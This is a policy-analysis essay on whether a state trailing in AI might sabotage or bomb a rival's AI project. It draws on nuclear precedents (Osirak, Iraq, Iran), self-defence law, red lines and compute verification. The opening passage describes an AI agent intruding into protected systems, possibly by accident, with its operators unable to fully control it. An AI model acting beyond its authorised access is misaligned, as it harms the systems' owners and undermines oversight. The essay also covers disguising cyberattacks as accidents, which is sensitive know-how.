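The other government would call the intrusion an accident whether or not it was one, so asking would not settle the matter. Better evidence would have to come from the laboratory's records of the agent's instructions and actions. Those records might also reveal how capable the model was, so the leader would be reluctant to share them, and a suspicious rival might think they were forged. The US–China channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 lets the two governments exchange explanations, but it does not give either government a reason to believe what the other says.

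As accidents become more common, an intrusion becomes weaker evidence of hostile intent. If nine in ten serious intrusions by AI agents were accidents, a government that discovered one and knew nothing else about it should put the chance that it was an attack at 10 per cent. An attacker can exploit this by making its operation look like an accident. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS about AI-driven cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis, the attacker disrupted systems and altered the data that people used to make decisions. CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow an American mobilisation this way while leaving it unclear what was happening.

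Even a real accident might not reassure the trailing state much. It would learn that the leader had a model able to enter protected systems and that the people in charge could not always control it, but nothing about the leader's intentions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider loss of control a reason for sabotage in its own right. A government that fully believed the leader's explanation could still decide that the project was too dangerous to leave alone.

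### Whether a strike would still help

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their models' cyber capabilities in 2026, but a government that wanted a weapon would have good reason to keep it secret. The trailing state might still notice on its own that its spies were losing access to the leading state's networks. A careful leading state could hide this, though, by repairing its systems slowly or leaving a few unimportant ones open.

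The ability to break into hardened military networks would be a more specific sign of a disabling advantage than a building site or a budget, because it could be part of that advantage. But outsiders are unlikely to see that ability demonstrated. They can see strong performance in simulations or a sudden improvement in the leader's defences, but they would also expect both from a company that sells good security software.

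The biggest weakness of this trigger is that it may come too late. Once the leader has trained the model, it can store copies in many places, so destroying a data centre would not eliminate the model. It can also use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks, which makes covert sabotage less likely to succeed. By the time the trailing state had convincing evidence of the capability, a strike might have too little chance of working to be justified, however confident the state was in that evidence. An earlier strike would have to rest on a guess about what the leader's next general-purpose model could do.

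The trailing state might do better to strengthen its defences and catch up. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) warns that models like Mythos could widen the gap between rivals "overnight", but also expects China to develop comparable technology. Michael McCaul, a member of Congress whose committee had received briefings on Mythos, said in July that China was three to five months behind, according to Defense One. If he was right, China's best course was to protect its most important networks for a few months until it had a similar model. But a leading state that expects to lose its advantage so soon has a reason to use it quickly, and the trailing state would not know whether it intended to.

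## Iraq and Iran: uncertain intelligence and the law on imminent threats

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent a disabling advantage. The closest precedents for acting on such uncertain evidence are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. In each case the attacker was ahead of its target. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly had some, while Iraq and Iran had none. These cases therefore show little about whether a weaker state would strike a stronger one, but they show what evidence governments have accepted and how they justified acting on it.

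### Osirak: a deadline without proof of a bomb

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft heavily damaged Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building with French help near Baghdad. Reactors can produce plutonium for bombs, and the Israeli government was convinced that Iraq wanted this one for that purpose. Outside evidence was less clear. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council (1981) noted testimony from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, that its safeguards in Iraq were working satisfactorily. Israel called the raid anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn it.

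Israel chose the date for a simpler reason. Iraq was due to load the reactor with nuclear fuel within months, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government argued that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Outsiders could see this trigger coming and had time to act on it. They could infer that Israel would soon lose its chance to strike without the risk it described, but not whether Iraq would go on to build a bomb. Begin also faced an election three weeks later, which gave his critics another explanation for the timing.

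The raid may have made the danger worse. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011, using Iraqi sources, that Saddam Hussein committed himself to a serious weapons programme only after losing the reactor. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. A leading state could likewise respond to the bombing of a data centre by moving the work somewhere harder to find, which would leave its rival knowing less than before.

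### Iraq in 2003: when inspectors find nothing

American intelligence agencies had missed much of that secret programme, and in 2002 they made the opposite mistake. In a National Intelligence Estimate that October, most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq could have a bomb within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad, but probably not before 2007 if it had to make its own.

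Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections in Iraq had turned up no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the US government afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

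A government that assumes its rival is good at hiding things can discount reassuring evidence. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure that a secret programme exists, and that inspectors would find nothing in 95 per cent of cases where there was none. If inspectors would miss a real programme 30 per cent of the time, a report that they found nothing should lower the government's confidence to 42 per cent. If it thinks they would miss a real programme 90 per cent of the time, the same report lowers its confidence only to 69 per cent. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so it was not foolish to assume that they could miss a programme there. A government that thinks an AI laboratory is hiding its best models would likewise learn little from a disappointing public release.

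The war fits Debs and Monteiro's model, in which fear of secret arming leads states to attack without proof. But the United States could have waited for better evidence, because the inspectors were still at work. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council on the same day as ElBaradei that he needed months to finish, not years. By then the United States had massed an army in the Gulf, which helped create the deadline because keeping it there through the summer would have been expensive and awkward.

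### Iran in June 2025: agreed figures and disputed intentions

Outsiders had much better numbers for Iran. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion, and centrifuges raise that share. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that on 17 May Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, almost 50 per cent more than in February. A change at the underground Fordow plant had raised its output to more than 34 kg a month. Going from 60 to 90 per cent is a short technical step, as Fortune (2025) reported.

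The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains that much, so Iran had material for nine bombs, and Fordow could produce enough for another every five or six weeks. Netanyahu (2025), in *Operation Rising Lion*, also spoke of nine bombs when he announced the attack on 13 June. But by the same measure, Iran already had enough for six in February. The growing stockpile was a good reason to worry all spring, but it did not give a reason to strike on any particular day.

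The figures also could not establish what Iran intended. Gabbard (2025), who headed the US intelligence agencies, presented their view to senators in March in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*. They judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also called the stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

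In April the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, estimated that Iran was months, not years, away from a weapon, though he called such dates arbitrary. His estimate is compatible with Gabbard's testimony because he was describing how quickly Iran could build a weapon, while her testimony was about what Iran had decided. Both had incomplete information. Iran had removed much of the IAEA's monitoring equipment in 2022, and the agency could no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran had.

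Israel claimed to know more, and its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, wrote that a "critical development" in Iran's covert weapons programme had prompted the attack. He called this the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran getting the bomb. Israel's UN ambassador forwarded his letter in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Just Security, an online law journal, cites media reports that Israel had learned of final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon. Such intelligence would be far more specific evidence than a quantity of uranium. But Israel has kept most of it secret, as the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* notes, so outsiders cannot judge how good it was.

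Israel also had a reason to act that did not depend on new intelligence. Its defence minister, Israel Katz, said Iran was "more exposed than ever" to strikes on its nuclear sites. An attacker needs less confidence about a rival's intentions when a strike is more likely to succeed, so Israel might have had grounds to strike even if its estimate of Iran's intentions had not changed for months. There was also a diplomatic deadline. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and Israel attacked on the 61st, two days before the next round of talks.

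Outsiders knew less about Iran's uranium after the war because the IAEA stopped its inspections there once the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) reports that in mid-September the agency still could not verify what had happened to about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

American intelligence gave little support to the idea that a nuclear threat triggered the next war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Gabbard testified in March that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, according to Zeale, a small news site. She left it to Trump to justify the White House's claim of an "imminent" nuclear threat. According to the advocacy site United with Israel, Netanyahu argued that Iran had wanted to bury its nuclear and missile production under a mountain, too deep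 for American B-2 bombers to reach.

This resembles Israel's reasoning in 1981, when it also acted because it would soon be unable to strike on acceptable terms. If the leader in AI hardened its data centres or moved them underground, as some analysts advise, a trailing state could make the same argument.

### The law on striking first

International law forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (quoted in TRT World Research Centre, *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order*). On the strictest reading, a state cannot use force in self-defence until an attack has begun.

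Many lawyers allow slightly earlier action, based on the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no time to deliberate. A state that saw its enemy fuelling missiles for launch could probably meet this standard, but not one that only feared what a rival might be able to do next year.

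After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some governments and lawyers argued that an enemy with weapons of mass destruction might give no warning. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt proposed a test for such cases in 2003 and applied it to Iran in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025). Under this "last window of opportunity" test, a state may strike first if its enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attack, the enemy is capable of attacking, and waiting would forfeit the last chance of an effective defence. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and has no legal basis without the UN Security Council's approval.

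Schmitt thinks lawyers could reasonably argue the Iranian case either way. Iran had no nuclear weapon, but he thinks it fair to take into account one that it might soon acquire and then hide underground. He also thinks a state that repeatedly calls for another's destruction should bear the risk that its rival will believe it. The weak point in Israel's case was the scheduled talks, which suggested that Israel still had another option.

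Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor of international law, goes further and concludes in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) that the strike was lawful. He relies partly on the Chatham House and Bethlehem principles, two sets of guidelines on self-defence. Under the Bethlehem principles, whether an attack is imminent depends on factors such as its probability, the harm it would do, and whether a better opportunity to stop it is likely to come.

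These factors closely resemble p, L and the value of waiting in the earlier calculation, and the wider reading has some of the same weaknesses. An attacker that had to be 60 per cent sure before launching missiles needs to be only 6 per cent sure if it describes the threatened loss as ten times as great. Schmitt's original test guards against this by requiring that the threatened attack be almost certain, but his allowances for nuclear threats weaken that protection.

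Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, objects in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the wider reading makes self-defence virtually the same as preventive war. He would require persuasive evidence that the enemy could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and had taken concrete steps to prepare one. He found no public sign that Iran was preparing such an attack. Middle East Eye reports a similar argument by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who says that most international lawyers consider preventive self-defence untenable. Gill and Milanovic seem to describe current law more accurately than Tsagourias does, since only a few governments have endorsed the wider reading.

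Even the attackers did not consistently rely on self-defence. Just Security points out that Israel's letter never expressly mentions Article 51 or the right of self-defence. The United States did invoke Article 51 in a letter to the UN Security Council (2025), describing its strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan as collective self-defence against the threat from Iran's nuclear programme. Iran answered in its own letter to the UN Security Council (2025) that states may not use force against potential future threats, and cited Resolution 487.

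Israel drew much less criticism in 2007, when it bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Israel kept the raid secret, and Syria had little wish to discuss a site it had never declared. Gill does not treat the lack of protest as approval of a new legal rule. Planners may still conclude that they will need very little justification for an attack neither side admits to, which gives a trailing state another reason to prefer sabotage to missiles.

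### Could an AI project meet any of these tests?

A trailing state that bombed an AI laboratory would find it much harder to plead self-defence than Israel did. It would have to identify the armed attack it was trying to prevent. A nuclear strike would count, but a leading state with a disabling advantage might never need to attack anyone. It could demand concessions that its rival could no longer refuse. The trailing state might fear this as much as a war, but a threat to its bargaining power would not give it a right to use force in self-defence.

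| Legal test | What the attacker must show | AI project with no planned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read strictly | An armed attack has begun | Fails |
| *Caroline* standard | An attack is so close that there is no time to deliberate | Fails |
| Last window of opportunity | The rival is committed to attack and capable of it, and this is the last chance to stop it | May meet the last condition, but not the first |
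| Preventive self-defence, which most lawyers reject | A grave threat may develop later | Might pass |

The trailing state's best argument would be that the window for action was closing, because a strike might achieve little once the leader had a finished model. Capability would be harder to prove than with nuclear weapons, whose effects are well known, because nobody has shown that an AI system can disarm a nuclear power.

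Showing that the leading state had committed itself to attack would be harder still. Schmitt could point to 25 years of threats by Iran's supreme leader to see Israel destroyed, but the American and Chinese governments do not speak about each other in that way. The usual evidence about AI, such as a company's claim that its model leads a quarter of its research or has reached a critical level of hacking skill, does not show that a government has decided on war.

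If the trailing state learned from a stolen war plan that the leader intended to disable its nuclear forces with a new model, and had begun to prepare the operation, it could make a case for a preemptive strike much like Israel's. That case would rest more on the plan than on the model's capabilities.

A government that chose cyber sabotage might avoid some of these questions. The Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, counts such an operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Malware that quietly spoiled a training run might not meet that threshold, although it could still breach other rules. It is harder to argue that Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel allegedly used against Iranian centrifuges, fell below the threshold, because it physically damaged the machines.

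### When a data centre is a military objective

Once a war begins, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, no matter who started it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how this law applies to computing. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage.

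Whether a data centre counts as a military objective depends mainly on how an enemy's armed forces use it now and whether they will use it in future. A site that processes military intelligence or runs military AI will usually qualify. A site doesn't qualify merely because its owner has a contract with an army, or once trained a model there that the army now uses elsewhere. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat the site as civilian.

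Civilian customers give a site only limited protection. One lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, military use can make the entire facility a target. An attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but lawyers disagree about which harm counts. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian parts of a building that the attacker cannot hit separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts it.

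Iran tested these rules early in the 2026 war. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reported that Iranian drones or missiles had struck three Amazon data centres in early March, in what may have been the first deliberate air strikes on such sites. The strikes took the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Amazon said that Iran had hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026).

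Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks. But there is no public evidence that it used these three sites, and US rules generally require military data to stay inside the United States or on its bases. Boulanin, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2026), said the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian, which would make the strike unlawful.

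Iran was already at war and hitting many kinds of targets in the Gulf, and its attacks on data centres were not an attempt to stop an AI project. They are relevant to a trailing state mainly because they show how easily drones can take a data centre offline. Kahn reported Winter-Levy's remark that an attacker may only need to knock out some of the chillers.

The law on targets can protect the AI site that a state afraid of superintelligence has most reason to fear. In a war, that state could lawfully bomb a site that ran last year's model for the leading state's generals. A site that was training a far more dangerous successor, but had no military user yet, would probably be civilian. Its owner might sell the new model to the armed forces one day, but a merely speculative military advantage does not justify an attack. The site could become a lawful target if the leading state's government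 had firmly decided to use it for military operations, but an outsider would need very good intelligence to know that.

### Uranium can be weighed

Israeli and American officials could start from roughly the same figure for Iran's uranium. That figure meant much the same from one year to the next, because the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb does not shrink much. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few civilian uses, and Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing it. Even so, Gabbard saw no decision to build a bomb, while Netanyahu believed he had to stop the programme that month.

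AI has no agreed measure equivalent to a stockpile of enriched uranium. Compute is the closest candidate, but on the estimates discussed earlier, the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 2.5 and 10 each year. If the same were true of uranium, the 42 kg needed for a bomb this year would fall to between 4 and 17 kg next year. Compute also has far more civilian uses than 60 per cent uranium. Figures for automated research measure the danger more directly, but OpenAI reports how long its agents run and Anthropic reports what share of the work its model leads, so an analyst cannot use them to compare the two companies.

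The IAEA also had inspectors in Iran. On 28 May 2025, sixteen days before Israel attacked, they checked which centrifuges at Fordow were enriching uranium and to what level. No international agency has the right to inspect an American or Chinese AI laboratory in this way. A government that wanted to strike one would have to persuade its allies that the danger existed before it could argue about the rival's intentions.

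## Attempts to settle the threshold in advance

The inspectors at Fordow gave Israel and its critics a shared set of figures to argue about. A government watching a foreign AI laboratory has nothing comparable, but before a crisis it can decide what evidence would justify an attack, and perhaps tell its rival. It can also try to make AI projects easier to assess, or protect itself well enough that a wrong assessment matters less.

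### If the United States fell behind

Much American writing on this subject casts China as the trailing state. The CNAS report of August 2026 also considers the reverse. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, asks how Washington should prepare for the possibility that China builds AGI first. He divides the competition into the four phases listed earlier. By the reasoning of the previous sections, a strike could achieve something different in each:

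| Phase | What a strike could achieve | What the attacker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Delay work that might fail anyway | Whether the rival's project is unusual at all |
| The rival is on the cusp of AGI | Perhaps stop it in time | How many months remain, and where the work is |
| Only the rival has AGI | Slow its use, though copies may survive | Whether the rival can turn AGI into military power |
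| Both states have AGI | Little beyond ordinary war damage | Whether the rival's system is much better |

The case for an attack is strongest in the second phase. But if the phases blur together, as Stokes warns they may, an American president might go from the first to the third without ever being confident that the country was in the second.

Stokes wants the government to keep records on the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. These records would help with the Bayesian calculation, in which analysts had to guess how often a harmless project shows an alarming sign. An agency that had followed thirty laboratories for five years could count how many had hoarded chips or kept a model in-house without anything dangerous following, and replace the assumed 20 per cent with a measured rate. It would still have to guess the rate for dangerous projects, because it would probably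 never have seen one.

He also recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. RAND's exercises don't quite do this. As Predd and colleagues explain, each one presents players with an acute crisis, so the designers have already decided when the government must respond. An exercise about timing could give several teams the same intelligence reports, one at a time, and have each team note which report would first lead it to act. If the teams chose very different reports, officials would learn that the threshold depended heavily on who was making the decision.

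### The report and its headlines

News stories made Stokes's report sound like a plan of attack. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents bombing as his advice. In the report's summary, Stokes recommends the exercise and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

Stokes does discuss attacks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar quotes his description of missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. This ranking agrees with the earlier calculation, in which covert sabotage required much less certainty than an air attack. Stokes declines to judge whether or when AGI will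 emerge, and assumes its arrival to explore the consequences, although both articles say he considers it inevitable.

Stokes wants Washington to begin assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relies on the South China Morning Post. It is sensible to start early, because officials setting a standard of proof are under less pressure in a quiet year than when an adviser insists that the chance to act will be gone in a week. They would have to keep revising the standard, though, since one based on today's chips and algorithms could be obsolete within two years.

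### How the report looked from Beijing

An opinion article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. An opinion article doesn't establish what the Chinese government thinks, and this one also describes the report as advocating strikes, which goes further than Stokes's recommendations.

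The article still shows how such planning can look from the other side. It emphasised Stokes's White House career and CNAS's links to officials, and suggested that the most extreme ideas might later become policy. A Chinese analyst could reasonably worry about that. Beijing may read an American study of when to attack as a sign that Washington is already considering an attack, even though the study is meant to prevent a rash decision.

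Official Chinese statements that month were much milder, though they concerned talks with Washington, not Stokes's report. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new AI dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A paper on the website of CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that no country can manage the worst risks of AI alone. An American official could not learn from any of this which developments in American AI Beijing would find intolerable.

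### Drawing the line in public

A trailing state could remove uncertainty about what would trigger a strike by announcing its red line. The leader could then no longer cross the line by accident, but it would also know how far it could safely go.

Israel's experience with Iran illustrates both effects. In September 2012 Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20 per cent enriched uranium to make a bomb after further enrichment. Analysts put that amount at about 240 kg. Iran stayed below it for the next year, partly by converting some of the uranium into material for reactor fuel. During that year it also installed thousands more centrifuges, which would have made the remaining enrichment faster if it had decided to build a weapon.

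An AI company could do something similar more easily. If the line were a training run of a certain size, the company could split the work into smaller runs or find a more efficient method. If the line were a score on a hacking test, the company could stop running the test. A line that covered every route to a dangerous system would probably also cover a lot of ordinary business.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose a trailing state announces that it will attack any data centre above 2,000 MW, but its estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, the worst case for most of Epoch AI's estimates. A 1,500 MW site might then look like 2,100 MW and provoke an attack, while a 2,700 MW site might look like 1,930 MW and escape one. A cautious leading state would have to stay below about 1,430 MW to be safe from such an error, while a reckless one could build almost twice as much and still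 might not be detected. The states could narrow this gap by sharing measurements, but they would first have to agree to inspections.

A public line also restricts the government that draws it. In August 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a nerve-gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and American officials blamed the Syrian government. Obama prepared air strikes, asked Congress to approve them, and then accepted a Russian-backed deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Critics accused him of damaging American credibility, although the deal removed weapons that air strikes might have missed.

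Fear of such criticism could push a government towards war. In the earlier example, missiles made sense only when the trailing state was at least 60 per cent sure of the danger. If it would lose 5 points through damaged credibility by doing nothing after an apparent violation, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The evidence would be no better, but the government would have made restraint more damaging to itself. It could avoid part of this loss by describing the line to its rival in private, so that voters and allies would not hear of it.

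Brundage prefers limits that rivals agree on together. He wants states to adopt baseline safety and security standards, check compliance, and respond to violations in steps, beginning with restrictions on trade and access to chips. Military action would remain possible in extreme cases. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the offender would have broken an existing, well-defined rule. This distinction is useful because a leader is more likely to respect a limit that also binds its rival. However, it depends on both governments accepting the rule, and a state that never signed would see little difference between enforcement and attack.

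### Would faster progress be safer?

Some of the ambiguity might disappear by itself as the technology matures. Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI, during a long period when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks this period would be shorter if AI developed quickly and openly. AGI might then reduce misunderstandings further by helping leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

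Under her argument, governments and competing companies would need to see test results, the scale of training and some information about new models, but not the models themselves. She accepts that a state might fall behind if it revealed its progress and a rival did not, so she suggests proceeding in small steps that each side can check.

Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies in a hurry cut corners. He wrote in 2025 that developers had sometimes held back a finished model for many months two years earlier, but were now giving outside testers days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Faster development would also give governments less time to set up hotlines.

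Shortening the ambiguous period reduces the total risk of war only if haste does not raise the yearly risk too much. For example, if the period lasted ten years, with a 2 per cent chance of war each year, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. Cutting it to three years would reduce the total to 6 per cent if the yearly chance stayed the same, but would raise it to 22 per cent if haste increased the yearly chance to 8 per cent. The total risk would be the same for both periods if the yearly chance in the shorter one were about 6.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, so the case for speed rests on a guess about how much haste increases the danger.

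Faster AI progress would probably strengthen the motive for a strike considerably, though it would also shorten the time in which one could happen. In Powell's model, a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size.

Kreps and Brundage also assume very different speeds of AI progress. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so even if it came sooner, there might still be a decade for diplomacy. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

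Openness is the more persuasive half of Kreps's proposal, and states could pursue it without developing AI faster. But in 2026, faster progress gave governments and companies more to hide, and they moved away from openness in important respects. Washington restricted exports of Anthropic's strongest models, Chinese officials discussed limiting access to China's, and Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's public study.

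### Separating military AI from civilian AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose making military and civilian AI easier to tell apart. They think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. States can regulate a weapon when outsiders can distinguish it from civilian goods, or when inspectors can check it without learning much else. Military and civilian AI are often identical and used throughout the economy, so an inspector who looked closely enough to find the military part would also see many trade secrets.

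One proposal is an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military systems. The standards might require distinct hardware, particular safety protocols or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for approved products, help with compliance costs, and exclude firms that didn't join from valuable markets.

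Such standards could prevent some false alarms. If the leader ran its military AI only on distinctive machines, a rival that found ordinary machines in a new data centre would have less reason to worry. The standards might also protect civilian sites in wartime by helping attackers tell which buildings are lawful targets. But generals might resist them because a labelled military data centre would be easier to bomb.

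Distinctive hardware would help much less with the project a trailing state fears most. A laboratory automating its own research, or training a general-purpose model like Mythos, could remain civilian under every rule of the cartel until a government took it over. In that case, the rival would learn that the system was military only after its owner had finished it.

### Counting and checking the chips

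Verifying how developers use compute might cover these general-purpose projects. As of 2025, Brundage saw the concentration of the chip industry as a promising start. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture them, and the Dutch company ASML makes equipment essential to manufacturing them. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so an inspector who knew where all the chips were could calculate the most computing their owners could do.

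The next step would be to account for how the chips had been used. Brundage suggests making sure that large amounts of a country's compute are "spoken for", and calls the rest dark compute. Special hardware might confirm that an AI system had kept certain properties or stayed within certain limits, without revealing its code. Inspectors could combine those confirmations with software audits, much as nuclear inspectors combine visits with satellite pictures and radiation monitors at the gates.

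He presented much of this as research that still needed to speed up, and noted that earlier arms control agreements took years to study and negotiate. Even the first step, counting the chips, was far from complete in 2026. ChinaTalk estimated China's compute that spring at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, with a range extending to 4.8 million. If China declared 2.8 million and inspectors confirmed the use of every one, as many as 2 million more could still be unaccounted for, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2 in June.

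How much of China's compute inspectors must count depends on what they want to rule out. On the assumptions used earlier, repeating a training run of Grok 4's size within 90 days takes the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. To rule out a secret run of that size, inspectors would have to account for all but 3 per cent of China's estimated compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a developer could reach the same ability a year later with 1 per cent of that total. A bid for a disabling advantage would probably need far more, so inspectors might tolerate more uncounted compute, but they would still have to decide how much.

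Verified declarations could still settle some disputes. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, inspectors could reassure Washington within a week by confirming that the Chinese chips were serving cloud customers. Their task would be harder if the customers and the laboratory's own researchers used the same model on the same machines, because they would then have to examine the content of the work.

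### Making the trigger matter less

A trailing state that cannot identify the right moment to strike could try to ensure that missing it would not be fatal. Frelinger and Mueller take this approach in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their aim is to avoid disaster whichever course the technology takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

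The second measure reduces L, the loss a trailing state would suffer from the leader's advantage. With C at 30 and s at 0.5, the threshold for a missile strike was 60 per cent when L was 100. If better defences reduced L to 75, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent, and if they reduced it to 60 or less, no amount of evidence would justify a strike. An intelligence agency could then be wrong about a rival's progress without bringing its country close to war. It is hard to prepare for a capability that nobody has seen, but paper codes and isolated command networks would still help against many kinds of attack, and a state can start on both immediately.

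A leading state has a different problem, which is to discourage others from attacking it. Mueller sorts the possible measures into three approaches:

- **Denial** makes an attack less likely to succeed. The leader can harden its facilities, hide them, or make sure that its work can continue after losing one. In the formula this lowers s.
- **Punishment** threatens retaliation, which raises C.
- **Reassurance** makes peace more attractive, through openness about the project or agreements to share technology. It can lower the rival's estimate of the danger, and it gives the rival something to lose by attacking.

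Punishment should work best against missiles, because everyone would know who had fired them. It is much weaker against sabotage. In the earlier table, the attacker lost 5 by carrying out covert sabotage, which became worthwhile at 25 per cent certainty. Suppose the leader threatens a response that would make the attacker lose another 20. If the leader were certain to identify the culprit, sabotage would never be worthwhile. With an even chance of identification, the threshold would be 75 per cent, and with one chance in ten, only 35 per cent. Investigators who can trace a cyberattack may therefore protect a laboratory more than a larger threat would.

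The approaches can also undermine each other. A leader that hides its best laboratory cannot easily reassure anyone by opening it to visitors. Sharing technology may calm a rival today but make it more dangerous later, as Powell's model suggests. Mueller's framework helps officials see these choices, but they still have to decide which danger is greater.

### When protection looks like preparation

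Denial carries the greatest risk of misunderstanding, because a rival may mistake hardening for preparation and strike before the work is complete. Hardening in secret would avoid giving the rival a deadline, but if its spies discovered the work, the rival would find the secrecy more alarming than the hardening itself.

Some protective measures are less alarming than others. Stronger security for model files makes theft harder, which every company with valuable software wants. Spreading work over several sites protects against power cuts and earthquakes as well as missiles. Hiding a site's existence has fewer commercial explanations, particularly when the company has announced all its previous data centres.

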